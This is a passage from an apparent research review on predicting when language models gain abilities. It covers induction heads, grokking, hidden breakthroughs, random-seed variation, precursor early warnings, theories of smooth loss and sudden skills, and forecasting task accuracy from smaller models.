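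Retries matter even more for the rare successes that Hu's group measured. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts looks harmless on any ordinary test. But if attempts are cheap and a program can check whether each one worked, 100,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Searching software for a flaw is often like this, because the attacker can run the exploit and see whether it works. Attempts to synthesize a pathogen are slow and expensive, so the same success rate would be much less worrying. Zero successes in 100 attempts isn't enough to distinguish a model with no ability from one that is dangerous when used by someone with a large computing budget.

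Smooth scores based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer require evaluators to specify that answer. This is easy for a sum, but there are many ways to break into a network, and a model may get better at one that the evaluators didn't write down. Hu's group avoided token probabilities for this reason and counted successes instead, which requires an automatic check and a safe place to run it. Evaluators also can't measure a skill they haven't thought of. According to Bowman, researchers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 how well it could pick up practical tasks from a few examples. Several months after the public had started using it, they found that it could solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning. The model had that ability all along, but a smoother metric would not have revealed it any sooner because nobody was testing for it.

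## Experiments that watch skills form during training

A published benchmark curve usually has only a few points, one for each model. In small experiments, researchers can train a model in a few hours, save a copy every few steps and test every copy, which gives hundreds or thousands of measurements of the same model. They can also examine the numbers inside it, train it again from a different random start, or change part of its design to see whether a skill still appears. This lets them see how suddenly skills form and whether anything inside the model changes early enough to serve as a warning.

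### Induction heads: a sudden change with a known cause

The best-studied sudden change in language models happens early in training, when they learn to use earlier text to predict what comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones because the model has more preceding text to use. The researchers measured how much this extra text helped a model by subtracting its loss on the 500th token from its loss on the 50th.

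This gap stayed below 0.15 for the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th. The final level was roughly the same for models of very different sizes. The change produced the only visible bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic, by comparison, would have a microscopic effect on that curve.

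They traced the change to attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. During the same window, some heads became induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it.
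2. The induction head looks for a token whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability of that token coming next.

In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model became much better during the window at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier times "Mrs" appeared.

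Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models can't combine two heads in this way, and they never made the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could use information about the preceding token directly, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. The evidence for large models is weaker, because the researchers did not remove heads from them and had only about 15 saved copies of each.

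This change is abrupt, but other researchers have since found that its timing is predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that it depends on two settings that a developer chooses before training:

tokens until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*B* is the number of texts the model processes between updates to its parameters, and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. So for this skill, researchers can use a small model to predict when a large one will acquire it. But Aoyama and colleagues could fit the formula only because others had already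 discovered induction heads and found a way to measure them.

The change may also be less abrupt inside the model than it looks from outside. According to a November 2026 review of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found that many induction heads develop gradually and that their contributions largely add up. The jump in performance came from their combined effect.

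### Grokking: progress before the test score moves

When induction heads form, the model gains the new ability at the same time. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network learns its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. Here the internal change comes before the improvement on new examples.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which wraps around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17 rather than 130. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), when it rose to nearly 100%.

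By examining the network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does the sum. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it rotates by an angle proportional to *a*, then by one proportional to *b*. Going past a full turn brings it back to the start, which is exactly what addition modulo 113 requires. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on

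cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This score is largest when *c* is the correct answer. For a single value of *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores for five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The five waves peak together only at the correct answer. As a check, the researchers deleted everything in the network's output except the parts at these five frequencies, and its loss fell by 70%.

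They then used the five frequencies to re-examine the training run. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method develops. "Excluded loss" is the loss on training examples when these frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Phase | Epochs | Training and test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
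| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Restricted loss keeps falling as the memorized answers disappear |

The final phase depends on weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's parameters during training. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorization, so weight decay gradually removes the memorized answers once the method works. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

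For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the method it would later use, but anyone watching only the loss would have seen no sign of it. Restricted and excluded loss are examples of progress measures, internal quantities that change smoothly before a skill shows up in behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies, so someone watching at epoch 5,000 would not have known which ones to track. The researchers also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

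Grokking is a poor model of frontier training in other ways too. The network sees a few thousand examples thousands of times, and when Nanda's group gave it enough examples, the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no study has shown that the numerical results carry over to the pretraining of large language models. It does describe similar sequences in language models. In one, attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before the model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing this attention pattern delayed the improvement.

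### Breakthroughs that the average loss hides

Induction heads show up in the loss curve because they help predict so many tokens. A narrower skill may form just as quickly without visibly changing the curve. If a model learns a thousand narrow skills at different times, each with its own small, sudden drop in loss, the overall loss curve looks smooth.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to find these hidden drops. Training moves a model's parameters through a space with millions of dimensions. POLCA selects a few dozen directions along which the loss is especially sensitive to movement. For each token in a test set, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction. It then groups tokens whose losses changed in the same way at the same time, on the assumption that they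 depend on the same skill.

The researchers first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of a sum require carrying a 1 from the previous column, and the researchers wanted to see whether POLCA could detect carrying without being given any information about it. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% when the tokens were grouped using POLCA. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 training steps, but 35.5% of the POLCA groups had their main breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

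The 35.5% figure is better evidence of when skills improve than of how suddenly they do, because Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where improvement speeds up most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The evidence that the changes are sharp comes from the shape of the individual curves. The researchers found similar curves in a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where the groups matched points of grammar, such as when to expect "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

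POLCA could in principle help find abilities that nobody has listed, because it starts from the data and not from a named skill, but it is still far from doing so in practice. Kangaslahti and colleagues analysed completed training runs, and a person had to look at examples from each Wikipedia group to decide what it represented. They also say the method is hard to apply to larger models because it requires calculating the directions and saving copies of the model frequently.

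### The same model trained hundreds of times

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much the outcome of training depends on luck. In these experiments, mentioned earlier, they trained copies of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. The copies split into those that had learned a task and those that hadn't.

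The experiments used two simple tasks. In one, 200 copies of the model at each size learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the other, 250 copies at each size learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The models had between 1 and 12 layers. The largest had around 50 million parameters, by a standard approximation, so each model could train on a single processor in a few hours.

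At many model sizes, some copies handled the longer problems well, others failed almost completely, and few were in between. On the counting task, a researcher who trained one model per size would have seen a sudden jump between one size and the next with seed 93, but steady improvement with seed 205.

On the addition task, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain model size, while the share of copies that succeeded (those with at least 20% accuracy) mostly rose gradually, as did the average score of the successful copies. The distribution as a whole changed abruptly only once, when the models went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two, and highly successful copies first appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this marks the minimum capacity the task requires. Most copies succeed only at a larger size, and a curve based on one run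 per size will usually show a jump near that larger size.

This variation between runs undermines the idea that an ability appears at one particular scale. Suppose that 20% of training runs at some size would produce a certain skill. A developer who trains one model of that size has an 80% chance of not getting the skill, and could wrongly conclude that the size is too small. Even if the developer trained ten models, there would be an 11% chance that none had the skill. The variation also matters for safety, because even if a developer tests a model thoroughly and finds no dangerous skill, a second run with the same recipe could still produce one.

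Making a model larger didn't always help either. On the counting task, widening the network at first lowered the share of copies that succeeded, then raised it. The copies that did succeed kept getting better, so someone looking only at the average would have wrongly thought the skill was getting worse.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the least likely token of each correct answer, so strict scoring had not created them. The split also appeared in a grammar task, where 80 copies per setting learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The correct question begins with "Does", but the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary gives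 "Doesn't". Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on such sentences. With six layers, most copies scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

To see whether larger models behave this way, Zhao and colleagues took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced their final layers with random numbers. They trained between 20 and 80 copies at each setting on a mixture of news articles and exam questions. MMLU scores again fell into separate groups, while the copies' training losses formed a single smooth peak. A developer could therefore predict such a model's loss very accurately and still not know which group its score would fall into. But the researchers attribute the sudden rise in MMLU scores to learning the multiple-choice format, so the groups may differ more in whether the models learned that format than in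 their knowledge of the subjects tested.

Frontier models may depend less on luck than these small ones, partly because they train on much more varied data. In the tasks on longer sums and grammar, the training data didn't settle which method the model should learn. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The share of randomly chosen settings that came close to the best possible loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for those with 134 million. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured loss rather than skills and varied settings rather than seeds. More directly, a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues, described in Barez's review, found that language models trained with different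 seeds mostly gained abilities at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially.

Barez and colleagues also use results of this kind to assess whether emergence is an artifact of the metric. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during a single run. They write that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Naomi Saphra co-wrote the review and the papers on hidden breakthroughs and random seeds, so the review's assessment of those papers isn't entirely independent. But the induction-head results come from a separate group and support the same conclusion.

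### Precursors as early warnings

If a mechanism forms before the skill that depends on it, a developer could watch for the mechanism and pause training when it appears. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective. Researchers take a finished model that has the skill, work out the mechanism, and then look for early signs of it in copies saved earlier in training. This can show that a sign came before the skill in that run, but not how often the same sign appears in runs where the skill never develops.

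Several papers from 2026 look for warnings of grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports that a measure of the curvature of the loss rises 600 to 1,600 steps before the test score does, while ordinary loss and accuracy give no warning. Some older indicators are of little use. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the overall size of the parameters, one of the most widely studied, typically changes only during the jump in test score or after it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) goes further than most by testing its alarm on new runs and reporting false alarms as well as warning time, but only 5 of the 17 test runs grokked. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), which studies an image model, an internal signal changed about eight epochs before accuracy did, but that result rests on one run per condition and on alarm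 thresholds chosen afterwards.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most thorough test of using a precursor to predict a skill in advance. Howe returned to induction heads and used the previous-token head, the first part of the two-head mechanism, as a warning that the second would form. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. All of them learned to complete repeated sequences, taking between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. He also trained 15 models that could not learn to do this, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and none of them triggered the warning.

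In the other 30, the previous-token head crossed Howe's threshold a median of 975 steps before the skill arrived, and the models crossed it in almost exactly the order in which they acquired the skill. An alarm based on the loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Before training any new models, Howe published a rule predicting that the skill would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the head crossed the threshold. The rule was right for all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and for 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language.

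Howe also tried to break his own rule by designing a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. He trained ten models on it that could not learn to complete repeated sequences, and the alarm went off in all ten. A stricter alarm, which also required the first faint signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms and a median of 1,900 steps of warning. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the skill, so a fixed delay could not predict when the skill would appear. Over 80 runs, a better rule was that the alarm came about 84% of the way to the skill, and this held in 5 out of 5 runs at a new learning rate.

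His work on grokking shows why such tests matter. When he first analysed one internal indicator, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning and looked like the best early warning of all. In a follow-up with predictions registered in advance, it gave warnings in runs that never grokked, and it turned out to be responding mostly to changes he had made to the training procedure.

Howe also examined saved copies of public language models. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head was visible after 1.07 billion tokens, but induction heads were absent. Both had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. He found the same order in two generations of the OLMo models. The Pythia results can also be used to check the formula from Aoyama and colleagues. With Pythia's settings of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens each, the formula predicts that the change starts at about 0.8 billion tokens,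 which is at least 0.25 billion too early. The prediction is good by most standards, but less exact than a correlation of 0.986 might suggest.

Howe's results prove that a precursor can reliably warn of when a skill will arrive, but the skill was one that every language model with more than one layer learns, and researchers had understood its mechanism for years. To build the same kind of alarm for hacking or designing pathogens, a developer would first have to know which mechanism the skill depends on. It would also need comparison models that can't acquire the skill, to find out how often the alarm is wrong. Such models may be possible for some dangers. Barez's review describes a project called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and these models did not acquire the knowledge. Identifying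 the mechanism is much harder, because a skill like hacking probably draws on many mechanisms, most of which also serve harmless purposes. An alarm tied to one of them could go off constantly, as Howe's did in the language he designed to trigger false alarms.

An alarm of this kind also works only once training is under way, so it can't help anyone decide whether to start a run. If the 84% rule held for a frontier model, a skill due on day 60 of a run would trigger the alarm around day 50. Ten days is enough for a developer to pause the run and test the model, but far less than governments would need to agree on a response.

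## Mathematical models of smooth loss and sudden skills

To forecast which skills a network will gain before training starts, a developer needs a theory that connects those skills with things the developer can choose or predict, such as the amount of text or the loss. Since 2023 several groups have proposed such theories, which explain how the total loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a useful toy model "should predict a curve, not merely offer an analogy", which is a good standard for judging these theories.

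### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea that a smooth loss curve adds up many small, sudden gains into a formula. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Networks learn in indivisible pieces, which the researchers call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list, and a network either has it or doesn't.
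2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. A larger network, or one that trains for longer, gets further down the same list.
3. The usefulness of quanta follows a power law. The quantum at place *k* in the list helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1).

Suppose that each token depends on one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from *b* to *a*. A network with the first *n* quanta then has a loss of *a* on the tokens they cover and *b* on the rest. The share of tokens that it has not yet covered is the sum of 1/*k*^(α+1) over all later quanta, which is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. So

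loss − *a* ≈ constant × *n*^(−α)

If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's size, and the loss follows a scaling law in size with exponent α. If text is the limit instead, and a network must see a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it, the exponent is α/(α+1). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula, in which the benefit of a larger network depends on the amount of distinct text.

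As a small example, suppose α is 1, the loss is 1 on an unlearned token and 0 on a learned one, and 1,000 examples are enough to learn any skill. The overall loss starts at 1.

| Skill | Share of tokens that need it | Tokens of text before the network learns it | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 1,600 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 6,600 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 15,000 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 26,000 | 0.135 |
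| 5 | 2.4% | 41,000 | 0.110 |

At 26,000 tokens the network goes from failing every use of the fourth skill to getting every one right, while the total loss falls only from 0.173 to 0.135. The thousandth skill on the list helps with about six tokens in ten million, and learning it removes only about 0.1% of the remaining loss. A chart of the loss would look smooth at that point, even though the network learned each skill in a single jump.

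Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built to fit it. The data contained 500 puzzles, each asking whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros added up to an odd number, and some puzzles were much more common than others. The total loss of small networks fell along a power law, but the networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) later derived the full scaling formulas for a simplified version of this task, including the constants that the original derivation had left open.

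The evidence from language models was mixed. Among about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues found some whose loss dropped at one model size, as the theory requires. But the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest these tokens depend on many quanta at once, though they admit a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters of a small model mattered for predicting them, and checked whether the group sizes followed the power law the theory predicts. The slope was −1.24, and the theory implied −1.08. The difference is within their margin of error of at least 0.2, but the method is crude. It gave a slope of about −1.1 on the puzzles, where they knew the true slope was −1.4.

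### Predicting when a skill arrives from how often it is used

In this theory, when a network learns a skill depends on how often the skill helps predict a token and how many examples the network needs. A developer could estimate the number of examples needed from skills that earlier models learned. The skill's frequency is a property of the training text, which exists before the run, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that estimating it could help forecast future abilities. But a forecaster would need to know which tokens the skill helps predict. Their grouping method can't identify these for a future skill, because it uses only tokens that a trained model already predicts confidently. A skill's frequency in the pretraining text also doesn't determine what a model later learns through reinforcement learning.

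Learning time has also turned out to depend less on a skill's frequency than the theory assumed. In theory, a skill that is ten times rarer should take ten times as long to learn. In the puzzle experiment, learning time scaled as frequency to the power −0.81, so a skill ten times rarer would take about 6.5 times as long. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later study involving three of the four researchers behind the quantization model, trained a network on two puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer one.

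They call this the domino effect, because the network began to make rapid progress on the rare puzzle only after it had learned the common one. They attribute this to competition among skills over each update to the parameters. In a simplified mathematical version, plain gradient descent gives each skill a push in proportion to its frequency, so the rarer a skill is, the longer its delay. Some other training algorithms use only the direction of the combined push, not its size. The common skill mostly determines that direction until the network has learned it, after which the rare one can progress at full speed. Adam, a widely used algorithm, falls between these two types.

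These differences are large enough to make a forecast unreliable. Suppose a skill appears after 10 billion tokens of training. A skill ten times rarer would then appear after 100 billion tokens under the original rule, 65 billion with the exponent from the puzzle experiment, and 20 billion if the domino result applies.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that real language models learn in small jumps. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. A token's loss typically stayed high for a while, dropped within a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, with many early in training and progressively fewer later. The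 researchers could reconstruct how fast the total loss was falling by counting the tokens whose loss was dropping at each moment. When they gave more weight to texts whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen part of the run, the loss fell 11% faster.

This supports the main idea of the quantization model far better than the puzzles do, but a token is not a skill. Wang and colleagues fitted each token with a curve that has only one step, so it captures the main drop in loss and misses any smaller ones. They identified when each drop happened by looking back over training runs, so their result explains the shape of the loss curve but doesn't predict when any skill will appear.

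A smooth power law is not in itself evidence for quanta, because other mechanisms can produce one. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), transformers trained to predict random walks on networks of points followed scaling laws even when the data contained no power law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast loss falls with more text from only two properties of the language, which are how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their formula has no adjustable constants and matched models trained on two collections of text. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu attributes the smooth fall to overlapping features inside a network and to averaging over its layers. If one of these accounts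 is right, the total loss would fall smoothly whether or not skills come in discrete pieces.

### Combinations of skills

Most tasks people care about need several skills at once. Programming, for example, takes logic, knowledge of a language and understanding of what the user wants. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) asked what a given fall in loss implies for such combinations.

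Their theory uses only the reducible part of the loss. A scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models predicts a loss of about 2.05 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text. Of that, 1.61 is irreducible. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the loss should be about 1.83. The total falls by only 11%, but the reducible part halves, from 0.44 to 0.22. Arora and Goyal assume that the reducible part reflects the mistakes a model makes when tested on its understanding of a text.

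In their theory, understanding a piece of text takes *k* skills, drawn at random from a very long list. Because the draw is random, a small set of misunderstood texts can't contain far more than its fair share of many different skills. So if a model misunderstands few texts, it must be fairly good at most skills. In simplified notation, let θ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. Then all but a share *s* of the skills have an error rate of at most *e* whenever

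*H*(θ) < *k* × θ × *D*(*q*, *s*), where *q* = *s* × *e*/θ

*H*(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1−θ) ln(1−θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the misunderstood texts. *D*(*q*, *s*) = *q* ln(*q*/*s*) + (1−*q*) ln((1−*q*)/(1−*s*)) measures how unlikely it is that the worst skills would turn up in those texts so often. If each text takes eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, the formula guarantees an error rate of at most 31% on at least four fifths of the skills. If it makes mistakes on 5%, the limit falls to 17%.

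More surprisingly, each time the excess loss halves, the guarantee for single skills extends to groups twice as large, first pairs, then groups of four, then eight. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, while a large training set has perhaps 10¹³ tokens. A model that is competent in most of these groups must therefore have learned to combine skills in ways it never saw in training. This matters for predicting which abilities will appear, because nobody can list 10³² combinations, let alone test them.

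Arora and Goyal expect most of this progress to be gradual, and call it "slow emergence". Their guarantee is a lower bound, which limits its use for safety. Going from single skills to groups of eight requires halving the excess loss three times, which takes a thousand times the parameters and a thousand times the text, and therefore a million times the compute. The theory guarantees that the combinations will have emerged by then, but a developer worried about a dangerous one needs to know that it won't emerge earlier.

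Before training, a developer can use a scaling law to estimate the excess loss and then apply the formula, given a value for *k*. The result covers most skills but doesn't identify which ones, so a particular skill could be in the fifth that the guarantee leaves out. Arora and Goyal also say that their theory can't predict how fast models improve within a specialized area such as mathematics, and that it applies only to text like the training data.

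Experiments on combined skills suggest that the order of learning is easier to predict than its timing. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks. Some were simple, such as translating a word, and others chained simple tasks together, such as translating a word and then spelling it backwards. Models first passed a fixed accuracy at different times, but they mastered the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. A combined task appeared before at least one of the tasks it was made from in 22 of 76 cases, and no earlier than any of them in the other 54.

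The researchers also predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks by comparing how a model represents different tasks internally. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation. But to find a task's internal representation, they used questions that the model had answered correctly, so the method works only for tasks the model can already do at least sometimes. And when they based the predictions only on the simple tasks that make up the combined ones, the average error in predicted accuracy rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points.

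### Abilities that need enough connections

A skill can also appear suddenly because separate pieces of knowledge become connected. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a small artificial language in which things have properties. For instance, a man can walk and a telephone can ring. The network is trained on only some of the valid pairs of things and properties. To judge a new pair, such as a lawyer walking, it has to infer from their other shared properties that lawyers and men belong to the same class.

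One can picture this as a graph with things on one side and properties on the other, and a line between any two that have appeared together. With few lines, the graph consists of small islands, and most unseen pairs have no path between them. As lines accumulate the islands merge, and beyond a certain density one large cluster contains much of the graph. Physicists call this percolation. If lines appear at random between *E* things and *K* properties, the large cluster forms once the share of possible lines reaches about

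*p* = 1/√(*E* × *K*)

With 100 things and 400 properties there are 40,000 possible pairs, and the change comes after about 200 of them, or 0.5%. With four times as many properties, the change comes after about 400 pairs. So the amount of training needed should grow with the square root of the number of properties.

When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of properties, the point at which the network began to generalize to unseen pairs grew with the square root of that number, as predicted. But the square-root rule failed for a related task, unscrambling sentences about these properties. The starting point for that task grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties delayed it eightfold instead of twofold. When they doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

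The change at the threshold was also less dramatic than the word "emergence" suggests. The network's accuracy in matching things with properties had been stuck at around 15%, then climbed steadily with the logarithm of training time to 30–35%, slowly enough that a tester would have had plenty of time to notice. An earlier change in the same runs was much more abrupt. At around step 1,000, just after the network had mastered the grammar, it went from almost no ability to match subjects, verbs and objects to perfect accuracy.

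To use the percolation formula, a forecaster has to know what the pieces are, how many there are and how quickly training connects them. The researchers knew all this before training because they had invented the language. They say a predictive theory is sometimes possible if one can describe the structure the network is learning. Nobody has such a description for a skill like finding flaws in software. Even knowing the structure may not be enough to predict performance on a task that depends on it, as the scrambled sentences show.

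### Dangerous skills in these theories

The quantization model allows a complex ability to arrive gradually or abruptly. If hacking depends on many quanta spread over a long stretch of the list, a model's score will rise a little with each one, but it will jump if the quanta are close together or only one is still missing. Which happens depends on the data, so theory alone can't settle it. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation to describe data that can form either separate clusters, which a network learns one at a time like quanta, or a single continuous structure. Gradual and abrupt learning can also occur in the same training run. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), models learned to copy facts in a sharp transition, while skills that seemed to build on copying developed together without a sharp transition.

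None of these groups tested its theory on hacking or on designing pathogens. Even for harmless skills, Berti and colleagues note that nobody has checked most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue for an internal mechanism that would explain them. A developer therefore can't treat a smooth loss curve as evidence that the next dangerous skill will develop slowly. Sudden skills in toy problems aren't evidence that it will appear suddenly either, because researchers built most of those problems out of separate pieces.

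Havlík goes further, calling it practically impossible to predict when a network will gain an ability. He compares neural networks to the weather, and cites a finding that changing one initial parameter by a ten-billionth can affect training as much as a new random start. But that sensitivity doesn't necessarily extend to the timing of skills. When Wang's group repeated training with different random seeds, the loss on the same tokens dropped at nearly the same points. In the theories above, the main obstacle to prediction is missing information about how often a skill is useful or which pieces it needs, and better measurements could supply at least some of it.

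## Predicting task performance from smaller models and from loss

Developers use smaller models to forecast how a larger one will perform, even without a theory of skills. These forecasts are the most direct test of step 2 in the argument for a cap. Some have been very accurate, mostly on tasks where the smaller models already showed some skill.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law to the small models and uses it to predict the large model's loss from its training compute. A second curve then converts loss into accuracy on a particular task. This curve is usually S-shaped. It is flat while models are guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again once they get nearly everything right. For a test with four options, it might be

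accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(40 × (*L*₀ − *L*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The 0.25 is the score from guessing, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* increases. *L* is the model's loss, and *L*₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The 40 is an invented value that sets the curve's steepness.

| Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *L*₀ + 0.15 | 25.2% |
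| *L*₀ + 0.10 | 26.3% |
| *L*₀ + 0.05 | 33.9% |
| *L*₀ | 62.5% |
| *L*₀ − 0.05 | 91.1% |
| *L*₀ − 0.10 | 98.7% |

Suppose the scaling law predicts a loss of *L*₀ + 0.05, which gives a forecast score of about 34%. If the true loss is 0.02 higher, the model will score about 29%, and if it is 0.02 lower, about 42%. The same error would hardly change the score on the flat parts of the curve. An error of 0.02 is also easy to make. If the reducible part of the loss is 0.3 and the scaling exponent is 0.05, quadrupling the compute lowers the loss by 0.02.

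The second step is even harder when every existing model is on the flat part of the curve. Suppose the best model so far has a loss of *L*₀ + 0.10. Its true accuracy is 26.3%, but on a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves the score by about 1.4 points either way. The forecaster can't tell from the score that the model has begun to learn the task, let alone estimate *L*₀ or the steepness of the curve.

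Predicting loss also takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They found no visible law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. When they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated further. Each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss, which matters more the further the curve is extrapolated.

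### What OpenAI and Meta predicted

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from 2023, contains the best-known successful forecast. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, the set of programming problems mentioned earlier, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For this it skipped the loss and fitted a power law directly to the pass rate:

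average of −log(pass rate) = α × *C*^(−*k*)

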